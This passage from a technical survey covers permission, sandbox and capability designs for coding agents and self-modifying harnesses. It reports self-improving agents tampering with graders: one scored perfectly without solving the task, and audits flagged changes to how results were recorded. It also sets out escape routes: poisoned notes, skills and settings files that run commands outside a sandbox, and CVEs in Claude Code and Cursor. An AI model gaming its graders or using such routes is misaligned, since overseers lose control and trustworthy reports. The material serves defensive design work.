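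ZTAC held 14 of the 74 attacks for review, so it contained them only until a person decided. If the reviewer approved all 14, as many as 16 attacks could succeed, including the two that hid a secret in permitted traffic. That is still far fewer than 56, but users who approve 93% of prompts might let many of the 14 through. ZTAC does make review easier by showing the real file, and it produced only eight prompts in the 46 ordinary operations.

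ZTAC's inability to support some workflows is a serious limitation. It doesn't let the programs it runs start other programs, so builds that rely on subprocesses fail, and many test suites presumably would too. It also blocked creating a Python virtual environment and a form of `git commit` that adds changes after review. The delay is trivial by comparison. An empty request takes a median of 4.0 milliseconds, mostly to save a record that prevents anyone from replaying the request. Programs take 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer to run than they would without ZTAC.

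ZTAC has 3,164 lines of trusted code, not counting the libraries it uses. That is small enough for a careful reviewer to read, as Anderson's third condition requires, but Commey still found eight flaws while building the tests. Seven were mismatches within ZTAC between a name and the object it was meant to identify. In one, an approval was tied to the name in a request, so it remained valid after that name came to refer to a different file. Commey fixed all eight flaws and added tests for them, but reports that extending the attack suite kept turning up new misleading names. These findings support Anthropic's preference for components that have survived years of attacks.

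### Checking code before it runs

A programming language can enforce similar limits before a program runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Martin Odersky and colleagues at EPFL have the agent write short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools one at a time. A program needs special values, called capabilities, to use files or the network, and the compiler records in each value's type which capabilities that value can use. Suppose a program receives access to a folder for one block of code. If the block tries to return a function that would read the folder later, the compiler rejects the program because the function's type shows that it still holds the access.

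The same method protects secrets. The library wraps confidential text in a container that accepts only functions with no access to files, the network or any other outlet. An agent can have a separate trusted model summarise a confidential report that the agent itself never sees. The group ran 131 trials with each of two models, including planted instructions and direct requests for secrets. With the container, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software repairs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with the typed interface and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of about five repairs.

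LACUNA, by Zhao and colleagues, uses the same type system but lets the model fill in parts of a running program. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece as a whole, so a rejected piece never leaves a task half done. But the model has to write valid Scala, and in one set of customer-service tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the code from a weaker model.

Neither system can check what happens inside an external program. In the date-parsing repair, the compiler can confirm that the agent may start `pytest`, but it can't check what the tests do. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend combining their method with a sandbox.

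### No common benchmark

CapScope's 3 of 75 and ZTAC's 2 of 74 look alike, but they come from very different tests:

| | CapScope | PORTICO | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the policy | A model's prediction from the request and file names | A contract written before the task | An operator's rules |
| Source of the attacks | A model that may or may not follow planted text | Models and scripts, some with instructions to reuse old access | Scripts that assume the attacker controls the agent |
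| What the closest comparison lacked | Separate authority for each agent | Revocation | Object checks, approvals and a sandbox around the agent |

In CapScope's test, an attack could fail because the model ignored the injected text. ZTAC's test used scripts that followed every instruction, so it was stricter in that respect, but it doesn't show how well a real model works within the limits. Many of PORTICO's figures count violations of the same contract that the monitor enforces, so a score of zero is less impressive.

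CaMeL and the two Scala systems were all tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and messaging. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, no attacks in AgentDojo's 949 injection trials succeeded against CaMeL or Odersky and colleagues' system, and 7 succeeded against LACUNA. With o4-mini, one attack succeeded against each system. But the benchmark has no coding tasks, so it can't help a developer choose between CapScope, PORTICO and ZTAC.

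### Does every action pass the check?

CapScope and PORTICO check calls that go through the harness's tool interface. As described earlier, current products also have hooks and local tool servers that run outside their sandboxes. Neither monitor would cover these unless the developer routed them through it.

In tests of ZTAC, when Commey removed the sandbox around the agent but kept the broker, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded. For example, the agent process could read another agent's files and edit the records of its own approvals.

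Shell commands are hard to check even when they go through the broker, because a single line can affect many files. PORTICO uses a catalogue to work out which files and network addresses a command involves, and refuses or asks about any command it can't classify. CapScope splits a compound command into parts and checks each one. Both methods depend on interpreting a command exactly as the shell and the program will, so here too the name the broker checks may not refer to the object the command uses.

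### Can anyone write the policy correctly?

Rashidi points out that every enforcement mechanism in the survey depends on a correct policy and that none deals with mistakes in writing one. Such mistakes are common. *Reparo* (2026) attributes them to complicated policy languages and to access requirements that nobody has fully written down. It describes a 2023 case in which Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of private data because a token meant for one dataset gave full control of a storage account.

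Models can write policies, as in CapScope, but they make mistakes. In *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026), fifteen models decided where data from sensitive tools could go, such as into an email or a file. They permitted at least one route too many in 182 of 285 decisions when they worked from descriptions of the tools. The number fell to 99 when they received the exact policy and only had to put it into the required form. With the policy, the three most advanced models made no such errors in 57 decisions, compared with 27 errors without it. Good models can apparently translate a policy reliably, but someone still has to decide what it should permit.

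An organisation can test a proposed grant by removing parts of it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for grants that come from instruction files in repositories, which may tell an agent to use particular files, programs or websites. The system runs a task with all the requested permissions, then repeats it with one permission missing. If the result still passes the tests, that permission was unnecessary. The system flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On average, each file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 to check.

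However, removing permissions one at a time doesn't always reveal the smallest grant. If the agent can fix the date test by either editing the source or upgrading the library, the task still succeeds when either permission is removed on its own. Both then appear unnecessary, even though the agent needs one of them. A passing run also shows only that this task could do without the permission.

Mistakes that grant too little access are easier to notice because the task fails. PORTICO's contracts sometimes ended access too early, and CapScope's predictions twice left out the file that needed repair. A developer who keeps hitting such failures may start writing broader policies, which would gradually undo their benefit. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long it takes to write or review a contract, so the everyday effort this approach requires is unknown.

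### What do permitted commands run?

Permission to run `pytest` includes permission to run the project's own code, which weakens CapScope's division between the runner and the patcher. The runner can't edit a source file through its tools, but the test process it starts can edit any file the operating system lets it reach. An outsider who can add a misleading message to a test can also add code to it, and that code would run without another tool call for CapScope to check. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a process sandbox as well. Their 3 of 75 result covers only attacks that relied on persuading the model.

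ZTAC handles this better because the broker confines each program it starts under the same rules as the agent's own requests. But these programs can't start others, which is one reason some of the workflows failed. Commey suggests that Linux control groups, which track all the processes a program starts, could allow subprocesses while ensuring that they end when the request does.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) instead examines what a program does while it runs. It intercepts system calls before the kernel carries them out and uses a model to check whether each one is safe and necessary for the task. A test could then read its data file but not a cloud key, even though both requests came from the same permitted command. Nobody would have to list every file in advance, but the model would become part of the trusted computing base, so security would again depend on a model's judgement. It would be safer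 to use fixed rules for files and connections that no test should touch, and leave only the remaining cases to the model.

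## What an agent can change about itself and where this defeats a sandbox

Allowing an agent to run only one test command limits it very little if it can rewrite the program that the command runs. The agent repairing the date parser can edit its test tool and its notes. Other agents can also change their instructions, settings and harness code, and some research systems spend weeks rewriting themselves.

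Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, describe self-modification as a repeated update of the harness around a fixed model. In round *k*, the current harness *H*ₖ₋₁ completes a batch of tasks. The system uses the records of those runs, *B*ₖ, to produce the next version:

*H*ₖ = Update(*H*ₖ₋₁, *B*ₖ).

The update step diagnoses failures, proposes changes to the harness and decides whether to accept them. A change counts as self-modification only if later runs load it. For example, an agent modifies itself when it saves a procedure for later tasks, but not when it appends a line to a log.

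### What each change affects and when

The table lists seven layers that an agent may be able to change, with an example of each for the date-parsing repair.

| Layer | Example of a change | When it takes effect | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Recording which tests are slow | When the harness next loads the notes, usually in the next session | The model |
| Instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` | Adding "run the date tests first" | At the next start-up, or when the agent consults the file | The model |
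| Skills | Saving a procedure for repairing parsers | When a later task calls for the skill | The model, and the shell if the skill includes a script |
| Tools | Rewriting the test tool | At the next call | The harness, or a shell it starts |
| Hooks and settings | Adding a command that runs at start-up | When the harness next reads its settings, often after a restart | The harness |
| Harness code | Changing how the harness shortens long outputs | When the new version starts | The launcher that starts the harness |
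| Improvement procedure | Changing how the system chooses between versions | In the next round of improvement | The program that tests and selects versions |

Wei and colleagues distinguish interpreted state, such as instructions and stored experience, from executable code. For example, editing a saved note changes interpreted state, while editing the function that retrieves notes changes executable code.

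Interpreted text, such as an instruction file, can change what the model tries to do but can't grant access by itself. In Claude Code, for example, the harness enforces permission rules rather than the model, according to Anthropic's documentation.

For the same reason, text is a weak way to restrict an agent. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) had one model improve another's harness by writing rules in a text file. The first rule was never to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from a repository that the optimising model had not seen, the number of runs that finished this way rose from three to six. The rise may be chance, but there is no sign that the written rule worked. In a version with code that blocked such finishes, there were none.

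The last column of the table matters most for a sandbox. A settings file may contain only data, but if it names a command that the harness runs outside the sandbox, an agent that can edit the file can run commands there. The rewritten test tool is executable code, but it adds no access if it always runs inside the sandbox.

The limits on a change can also depend on when it takes effect. Wei and colleagues describe a Codex plugin that lets the agent write new tools during a task and keep them for later ones. In a simulated office task, the plugin cut tool calls from 13 to 3, although the task took 54.9% longer. A tool the agent uses immediately runs under the limits that applied when the agent wrote it, but a change that waits for a restart may take effect under different limits or outside the sandbox.

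### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own harness. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on coding tasks instead.

The first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then ran 80 rounds of the following loop:

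1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a coding task and adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well.
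5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents made ordinary engineering improvements, such as adding a tool that could view selected lines and replace individual pieces of text, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

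The model didn't change during the SWE-bench run, so the gains came from the harness. They also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved harness solved 59.5%. In a comparison where the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving themselves.

The agents could not change the model's weights, the rules for keeping versions in the archive, or the way the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed the archive rules and parent selection because evolving them would have taken far more computing power, not for security, and they suggest that future agents could edit both. It would therefore be a mistake to treat either as a security boundary.

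A sandbox confined the agents, with time limits, limited network access and no way to modify the host. The researchers also monitored the changes, kept every archived version so they could undo a change, and did not use the agents on real projects.

### Why new code alone adds no authority

The agent that solved 50% of the tasks had no more access to files or the network than the one that solved 20%. As long as the sandbox boundary is intact, rewritten code has no more authority than the old code could have had. This follows from Miller and Shapiro's cautious bound, which is based on the assumption that a program will do anything it is permitted to do.

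Let *P* be the permissions that the sandbox enforces, and let *U*(*P*) be every effect that some program could cause with those permissions. If *A*(*h*) is the authority of harness *h*, then for the old harness *h* and any rewritten harness *h*′,

*A*(*h*) ⊆ *U*(*P*) and *A*(*h*′) ⊆ *U*(*P*).

The bound depends on the permissions and the programs outside the sandbox, not on the code inside, so nobody has to read each new version of that code to know its limits. Similarly, the seL4 proofs hold regardless of what code an attacker runs inside a partition.

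A new version may still cause more harm than the old one. It may be better at finding and using routes that were always open. An operator who relied on how the old code behaved also loses that assurance when the agent edits it. For example, a sandbox might permit network access that the original test tool had no code to use. After the agent rewrites the tool, only the sandbox's rules limit what the tool can contact.

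The bound also covers only one program in one sandbox. When agents copy themselves, their combined authority matters too. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) addresses this with rules for replacing, copying and rolling back agents.

The guarantee fails if the agent's state survives the session, if a program outside the sandbox runs what the agent wrote, or if the agent can write to its own permission settings or access graders and logs. Lampson's confinement rules help explain these failures, but Lampson wasn't writing about programs that rewrite themselves, so applying the rules to such agents is this reference's own analysis.

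### State that survives the session

Lampson's memoryless rule forbids a confined program from keeping information between calls. A self-modifying agent can't meet this rule because its changes must persist into later runs. The practical issue is therefore which later sessions can read what the agent saved, and what those sessions may do.

Lampson was concerned about secrets leaving through stored data. With a language model, stored data can also carry instructions into later sessions. Suppose the date-parsing agent reads a poisoned comment while it has no network access and copies the comment's instruction into its notes. A week later, a session with network access loads the notes and follows the instruction. The offline session's authority therefore included whatever the later session could do, even though its own sandbox worked correctly.

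Anthropic lists this kind of memory poisoning among its main concerns for the future. More of an agent's context now persists between sessions, including its memory, instruction files, working folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. If an attacker injects an instruction into any of these, the agent loads it again every time it starts. Anthropic expects more products to need classifiers that check saved state at start-up. These classifiers would presumably miss some injected instructions, as the auto mode classifier misses some overeager actions.

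*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills that add text to the instruction files an agent loads at start-up. The agent can't distinguish this text from the user's own instructions. The security company Snyk recommends inspecting these files after installing skills from untrusted sources.

Harmful text can change form and still influence an agent. *HarnessSafe* (2026) contains 328 test cases for influence that persists in an agent's harness, including 72 where it persists in memory and 84 where it persists in skills. In another 36, the influence moves from memory into a new or updated skill and then into a later, harmless task. Deleting the original note in these cases would leave the skill in place. Shah and Kathrotia also cite an experiment by Roesner and colleagues in which a few poisoned training tasks could lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that turned off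 security checks in later, clean tasks.

The most reliable fix is to give every session a fresh sandbox. Code execution in claude.ai works this way, but an agent there can't keep notes. If an agent needs notes, every session that reads them should be confined at least as tightly as the session that wrote them, which is the condition suggested by the KeyKOS factory. In the example above, the later session would then have no network access either.

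Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording where each saved memory, rule or generated tool came from and treating all of them as untrusted input. They concede that this mostly helps people detect problems and that strict permissions are still needed to limit the damage. They also recommend retesting archived versions whenever the safety rules change, because otherwise a system may return to an old version that scored well before a rule was tightened.

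### Files that other programs run later

Lampson's transitivity rule requires any untrusted program that a confined program calls to run confined as well. A natural reading of the rule also covers delayed calls, such as when an agent writes a file that another program runs an hour later.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes such a case in Cursor. The sandbox did not properly protect a repository's Git settings, which can include commands that Git runs automatically. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection could therefore make its own commands run outside the sandbox, with no action by the user. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5.

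Git worked as designed here. A developer can reasonably trust Git's code, but not the commands Git takes from a file the agent can write. The same applies to editors, build systems and any other program that reads commands from a project's files.

One fix is to make such files read-only for the agent. An example profile in OpenAI's documentation makes a project writable except for `.devcontainer`, a folder that describes the container an editor should use to open the project. The date-parsing agent has no reason to change this folder. Another fix is to run the later program in a sandbox with the same limits as the agent's.

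Read-only files can't solve the whole problem, because other programs will run the date parser the agent repaired. The developer may rerun the tests outside the sandbox, and the build server will run them too. Fully satisfying the transitivity rule would require confining all these programs for as long as they use the agent's code. In practice, a person reviews the change and then trusts it. Review is easier if the agent can change only a few source files and none of the settings that determine what other programs run.

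### Settings read before the trust prompt

A harness can also run someone else's commands before the agent has done anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user answered the prompt asking whether to trust a folder. The simplest was the start-up flaw described earlier, and the other two had much the same structure.

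A project's settings can expose credentials as well as run commands. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* mentions another Claude Code flaw, documented by Check Point Research, in which these settings could redirect the harness's traffic, including its authentication tokens, to an attacker's server.

Anthropic fixed all three reported flaws by waiting for the user's consent. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet.

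A trust prompt protects the developer from whoever wrote the repository, but not from an agent that changes the settings later, because by then the developer has already accepted the folder. Asking again whenever a settings file changes would help, but preventing the agent from writing to the file is a stronger protection.

### Settings that define the agent's own permissions

If an agent can write a file that sets its sandbox's limits or determines what the harness runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox fails Anderson's condition that a reference monitor must be tamper-proof. Lampson's rules also assume a supervisor that the confined program can't alter.

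MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) records a failure of this kind in Claude Code. The sandbox didn't protect a settings file that was missing when the session began, so code inside the sandbox could write that file. After a restart, the harness could run commands from it with the user's privileges. This is the weakness of path-based rules described earlier. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) dates the advisory to February 6.

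This flaw combined several of the failures. The agent could write a protected setting, the setting persisted after the session ended, and a program outside the sandbox acted on it. During the first session, the agent's commands would have stayed within the sandbox's file and network limits, so a test of those limits alone would probably have missed the problem. A better test would start a second session and check what has changed.

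Limits on time and money can fail in the same way. Shah and Kathrotia let one optimising model rewrite a small harness without restrictions. The model raised the limit on the agent's turns from 12 to 28, and average use per task rose from about 115,000 to 452,000 tokens (the units of text that models process). The experiment permitted this change, so it wasn't an attack, but it shows that a limit in editable code is only a default value. In a second method, an external check enforced a cap of 110,000 tokens per task. When the optimiser proposed raising the turn limit to 18, the check rejected the change because it pushed token use over the cap and lowered accuracy on validation tasks.

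Definitions of the harness can obscure this problem. Wei and colleagues count sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs as functions of the harness, which their update process may revise. They exclude only the final assessment, including the records that determine the result, from revision. They do call for independent safeguards on runtime privileges, but those safeguards need to be somewhere the update process can't modify. Shah and Kathrotia give a clearer rule, that an editable harness must never control its own permissions, graders or audit logs.

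Claude Code follows part of this rule. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a project's settings files can't switch on auto mode or the mode that bypasses permission checks, but they can select other starting modes, and a project's choice overrides the developer's own. In auto mode, the classifier trusts the remote repositories that were in the project's configuration when the session started. If the agent adds or redirects one later, the classifier doesn't trust the new destination.

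### Which settings files current products protect

The products protect overlapping sets of files in different ways:

| Product | Protected files | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | `.git`, plus `.agents` and `.codex` where these exist as folders | Read-only in the default writable sandbox, including everything inside them |
| Claude Code | A list that includes `.git`, `.claude`, `.vscode`, `.idea` and `.husky` | No automatic approval of writes in most modes |
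| Cursor | Git settings | Protected from the sandboxed agent since version 2.5 |

Claude Code's list covers both settings that affect the agent's permissions and files that other programs run later. The `.claude` folder holds the harness's own settings, `.vscode` and `.idea` hold settings for code editors, and `.husky` holds scripts that Git runs.

Anthropic makes exceptions for bypass mode and for planning sessions where bypass mode is available. In bypass mode, Claude Code can write to all these paths without asking, according to Anthropic's documentation. A developer who uses this mode therefore needs a boundary outside Claude Code, such as a virtual machine that doesn't contain their other files.

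OpenAI makes the folders read-only, which is stronger than a prompt because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It is also less convenient, because Git writes to `.git` on every commit. An agent in the default sandbox can edit the date parser but needs further permission to commit the edit. That inconvenience seems reasonable for a repair that a person will review anyway.

Codex's list doesn't cover a project's `AGENTS.md` file, which usually sits beside the source code. Developers may want agents to update this file, and its text can't change what the harness permits. But it can carry an injected instruction into the next session, so developers should review changes to it as carefully as changes to code. The editable test tool isn't on any of these lists either, because vendors can't know whether a particular project has one. If the harness runs the tool outside the sandbox, the developer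 has to protect it separately or run it inside.

### Graders and logs within the agent's reach

Lampson worried less about bad work than about leaks because bad work leaves evidence. An agent that can edit its tests or delete its logs can destroy that evidence without breaking any of the confinement rules.

The failure is more serious in a self-improving system, where scores decide which version runs next. An agent that can change its score can influence the program that selects versions, and therefore whatever that program controls. If the winning version goes into a product with wider access, an agent can gain authority by controlling the grader.

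In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues on false reports of tool use, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, because the scoring relied on records that the agent's own code produced. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a model to audit published runs of five self-improving systems. In all five, the model flagged changes that undermined the integrity of the process, such as changes to how a system measured or recorded results.

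Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping graders, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox, with logs that only accept new entries. In their experiment, they removed the Git history from each sandbox so the agent couldn't look up the original repair, and graded the results elsewhere with tests the agent hadn't seen.

An agent can still have its own tests. Wei and colleagues let an agent revise its internal checks as long as it can't change the final assessment. The date-parsing agent could therefore edit its test tool while it works, and the launcher could run the original tests with a separate copy of the tool before accepting the patch. If the repair requires changing a test, a person would have to approve that change first.

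A protected grader can still measure the wrong things. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks don't reflect safety, repeated selection could make harmful behaviour more common. For example, a version of the harness that skips a security check might finish more tasks in the time allowed and be selected for its higher score, without any tampering.

Repeated use can also make a protected grader less informative. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for accepting new versions. Let Δ be the true difference in average loss between a candidate and the current version, where loss runs from 0 to 1 and lower is better, and let Δ̂ be the difference measured on *m* fresh tasks. If each of *T* rounds has at most *K* candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison satisfies

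Δ ≤ Δ̂ + √(2 ln(*KT*/δ) / *m*).

The system accepts a candidate only if the right-hand side is below zero. With 80 rounds, one candidate per round, 200 fresh tasks each time and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.27, so a candidate would have to beat the current version by more than 27 percentage points. This is a worst-case bound, so smaller gains may well be real. The rule also requires new tasks in every round, even if the tests are kept secret, because scores on reused tasks have already influenced which versions the system kept.

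## Designs that hold authority fixed while the agent changes

An agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions without gaining authority if it can't modify the programs that limit it. Several systems from 2026 let an agent change what it can request, as long as the change doesn't expand what it may affect or where its information may flow. Suppose the agent repairing the date parser rewrites its test tool to upload the results to a website. It can now request an upload, but the upload should fail unless the agent already had permission to contact that site.

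### Visible actions, capabilities and the task ceiling

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, works out this rule in the most detail. Agent libOS is a runtime, a program that carries out an agent's file operations, commands and network requests on its behalf. For each agent, it keeps three things apart:

- The visible actions, *A*, are the tools and skills that the model can see and ask for.
- The capabilities, *C*, are those the agent holds. Some expire or work only a set number of times.
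- The task ceiling, *M*, is the most that the current task may use. A broad capability can't exceed a narrow ceiling, and a generous ceiling doesn't supply a missing capability.

A harness that offers the model a tool and then runs whatever the model asks of it treats the first item as if it were the second. Zhang separates them with a condition on every change the agent makes to itself:

Δ⁺*A* ⇏ Δ⁺*C* and Δ⁺*A* ⇏ Δ⁺*M*.

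Here Δ⁺ means growth and ⇏ means "does not imply". *C* counts only capabilities for resources that are outside the runtime or already existed, because an agent that creates a new object receives access to it. The capabilities and the ceiling can grow only if the host (the trusted software that launches the agent, or the person operating it) grants more.

Before agent *p* can carry out a request *r*, the runtime checks this condition, in which ∧ means "and":

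live(*p*) ∧ cap(*C*, *r*) ∧ ceiling(*M*, *r*) ∧ approved(*p*, *r*) ∧ budget(*p*, *r*) ∧ primitive(*r*).

A request is allowed only if the agent is running, holds a capability that covers the request, and has enough of its budget left. The request must also fall under the ceiling, and a fixed policy or a person must approve it. It must go through the runtime function that accesses the resource, so a new tool can't avoid the check by supplying its own.

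No condition can substitute for another. If the agent has no capability for the network, an upload fails even if a developer approves it. In Claude Code, by contrast, one approval can be enough to run a command outside the sandbox.

A second condition applies when a request sends data somewhere. The runtime attaches labels ℓ to data, recording how sensitive it is and how far to trust its source. In outline, data may go to destination *s* if

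(clear(*s*, ℓ) ∨ release) ∧ integrity(ℓ) ≥ *m*,

where ∨ means "or" and *m* is the lowest trustworthiness the operation accepts. The host keeps the list of destinations and what each may receive, so the model can't declare a website trusted. For some destinations, a person can release one particular piece of data once, but the data keeps its labels. When the agent combines data from several sources, the result takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trustworthiness among them.

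If the agent copies private source code into its notes, the notes become sensitive too. The agent then can't post them on a public issue tracker, even if it has a capability for posting there. A check on operations alone would miss this leak, because the agent is allowed both to read the code and to post to the tracker.

### Adding a tool, starting a child and restoring a checkpoint

An agent in this runtime can write a tool in TypeScript, register it and call it during the same task. Deno executes the tool, which is supposed to reach files and the network only through one function, `libos.syscall`. Calls to that function go through the same checks as built-in tools. The rewritten test tool would therefore appear in the model's list and read the files the agent may already read, but it would fail when it tried to upload anything. Loading a skill similarly gives the model new instructions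 and tools but none of the capabilities those tools need.

When an agent starts a child agent, the child gets its own memory and tool list. The parent can pass on only capabilities it holds, and the child's ceiling can't exceed the parent's. Messages between them keep their labels, so the parent can't make sensitive data look harmless by sending it through the child.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, and restoring one could bring back access that someone has since withdrawn. Suppose the agent could edit the parser on Monday, the developer revoked that access on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the developer starts a new agent from Monday's checkpoint. The new agent's capabilities satisfy

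*C*(new) ⊆ *C*(saved) ∩ *C*(current),

so it can't edit the parser. The runtime also drops capabilities that have expired or that had a limited number of uses. This is useful for any self-improving system that goes back to an earlier version after a bad change, since it can recover the old code without recovering the old access. Going back doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the runtime, such as pushing a commit.

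### Tests of Agent libOS

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks that included attempts to gain access by adding tools, starting children and reusing checkpoints. The table compares the full runtime with three simple alternatives and with versions that each lack one protection. The totals differ because the third column counts only effects known to have happened, and the fourth counts only permitted actions with a known outcome.

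| Set-up | Tasks completed | Unauthorised effects | Permitted actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called directly | 30 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tools with a confirmation step | 31 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Tools allowed or blocked by category | 24 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval at the resource | 32 of 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
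| Without separate memory for each agent | 33 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Without narrowing for copied agents | 33 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The first three rows are weak baselines because Zhang built them without the checks under test, and none is a real operating-system sandbox. The last three rows are more informative, but they also show that the evidence is thin. Removing the rule that narrows a copied agent's access produced one unauthorised effect, so the suite apparently has only one case where the outcome depends on that rule. The perfect score is good evidence that the code does what Zhang intended in these cases, but much weaker evidence that it would stop attacks Zhang didn't think of.

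The study with a real model covers 42 runs. Twelve of them tested four tasks, with three runs each: maintaining a repository, handling a customer's refund in a browser, reconciling conflicting research sources and analysing data. All 12 met the safety and task criteria, though a run also counted as safe if the model made a forbidden request and the runtime refused it. Even if the runs were independent, a system that failed 22% of the time would pass all 12 about one time in 20.

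In 15 of the other 30 runs, the model saw a short list of tools and could reach more through skills. In the other 15, it saw every tool at once. Both groups had the same authority limits. Every run reached the intended result, and 13 of 15 in each group also met the stricter criteria, which included choosing the right tool and ending properly. The short list cut the tool descriptions in the first prompt from about 92,000 bytes to 8,000 but raised the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6. A designer can therefore choose which tools to show based on cost and convenience, as long as security doesn't depend on that choice.

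Zhang cautions that these figures describe one model from one provider and don't estimate how often agents in general behave safely. Zhang also doesn't claim that the runtime eliminates prompt injection or can undo outside effects. Someone with direct access to the runtime's database could alter the records.

For the date repair, the runtime's most important limit is that it runs as an ordinary Python program, not a kernel sandbox. If the agent may start a shell or another native program, that program can use the host account's access without passing through the runtime's checks. The repair needs `pytest`, which is such a program, so any code the agent writes in a Python test could bypass the checks unless `pytest` runs in a container or virtual machine, as Zhang recommends for components of this kind.

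The runtime offers a fixed set of Git operations on one repository, switches off hooks, and stops if the repository's settings name certain outside helper programs. This would prevent an agent from using the runtime's Git to run a command it had planted in those settings, but it wouldn't protect a developer who later ran ordinary Git on the same files.

### OpenShell and policy changes that a person approves

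Agent libOS requires developers to run their agents on a new runtime. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* instead puts an existing agent inside a sandbox. According to its product page, the kernel limits which files and network connections the agent can use, even when it runs code it has just written. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks each outgoing request and, for some kinds of traffic, can allow reads from a service while blocking writes. Like the proxies described earlier, it holds the real credentials and adds them only after a request passes.

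In its launch announcement for OpenShell, NVIDIA argues that the worst arrangement is an agent with full access whose guardrails run inside the process they are supposed to guard. This argument is sound, and amounts to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. NVIDIA also says that Claude Code and Codex can run in OpenShell unmodified, and that even a compromised agent can't override the limits set outside it. The claim about a compromised agent is harder to accept as stated, because it holds only if the kernel and the supervisor have no exploitable flaws, and NVIDIA presents no test results to support it.

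OpenShell also lets an agent take part in changing its own limits. If the date repair turns out to need a newer library, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The agent tries to download the library, and the supervisor refuses because the policy doesn't permit the connection.
2. The agent proposes a change to the policy.
3. A "policy prover" uses formal logic to check whether the new permissions would stay within boundaries the operator has set. If they wouldn't, it identifies a specific action that would cross a boundary.
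4. The developer approves or rejects the change.
5. If the developer approves, the new policy takes effect in that sandbox while the agent is running. The system keeps a record of what it allows and refuses.

This design still follows the common rule because the agent can only request access. But the agent writes the request, so a prompt injection may shape its wording. A developer might read "allow access to the package registry" and approve it without noticing that the rule also permits publishing packages. The prover is the most promising part of the design because its result depends on the permissions, not the agent's explanation. But it can only check permissions that someone has modelled, so it could miss service behaviour that the model omits.

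NVIDIA mentions AI reviewers as well as human ones. An AI reviewer that could approve changes alone would be part of the trusted computing base, like the automatic approvers described earlier.

### Research systems that rewrite their harnesses

Research on self-improvement usually gives the agent more freedom to change its code than a product would, and uses simpler methods to keep its authority fixed. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started with a 49-line harness containing a short system prompt, a shell tool and a loop. The same model, with unchanged weights, used the harness to solve tasks and then to rewrite the harness itself.

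The agent could change every line except a fixed execution interface. This interface offers two calls, one that sends messages to the model and one that runs a shell command in the task's environment. It also records everything that happens. Each round then went as follows:

1. The agent attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks.
2. In a fresh session, it read the complete records of those runs and the graders' output, and edited the harness and a file of notes.
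3. A separate program checked the result. The edits had to stay within the harness and change something besides the notes. They could add no more than a set number of lines, which fell from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth. The new harness also had to complete a task with a stand-in for the model.
4. If the new version passed, it ran the next round. If not, the system kept the old version and asked the agent to repair whatever had caused the failure.

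With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the harness grew to 430 lines after five rounds, and to 524 after two more rounds on a new kind of task. The agent added ways to shorten long outputs, stop slow commands and review its answer in a fresh session. Over three repetitions of the first five rounds, its average score on tasks it hadn't seen rose from 55.7 to 60.6, compared with 59.6 for the same model in Codex. On five other benchmarks the gain was 12.5 points, but most of it came from one benchmark where the original harness often failed because its search results were too long for the model.

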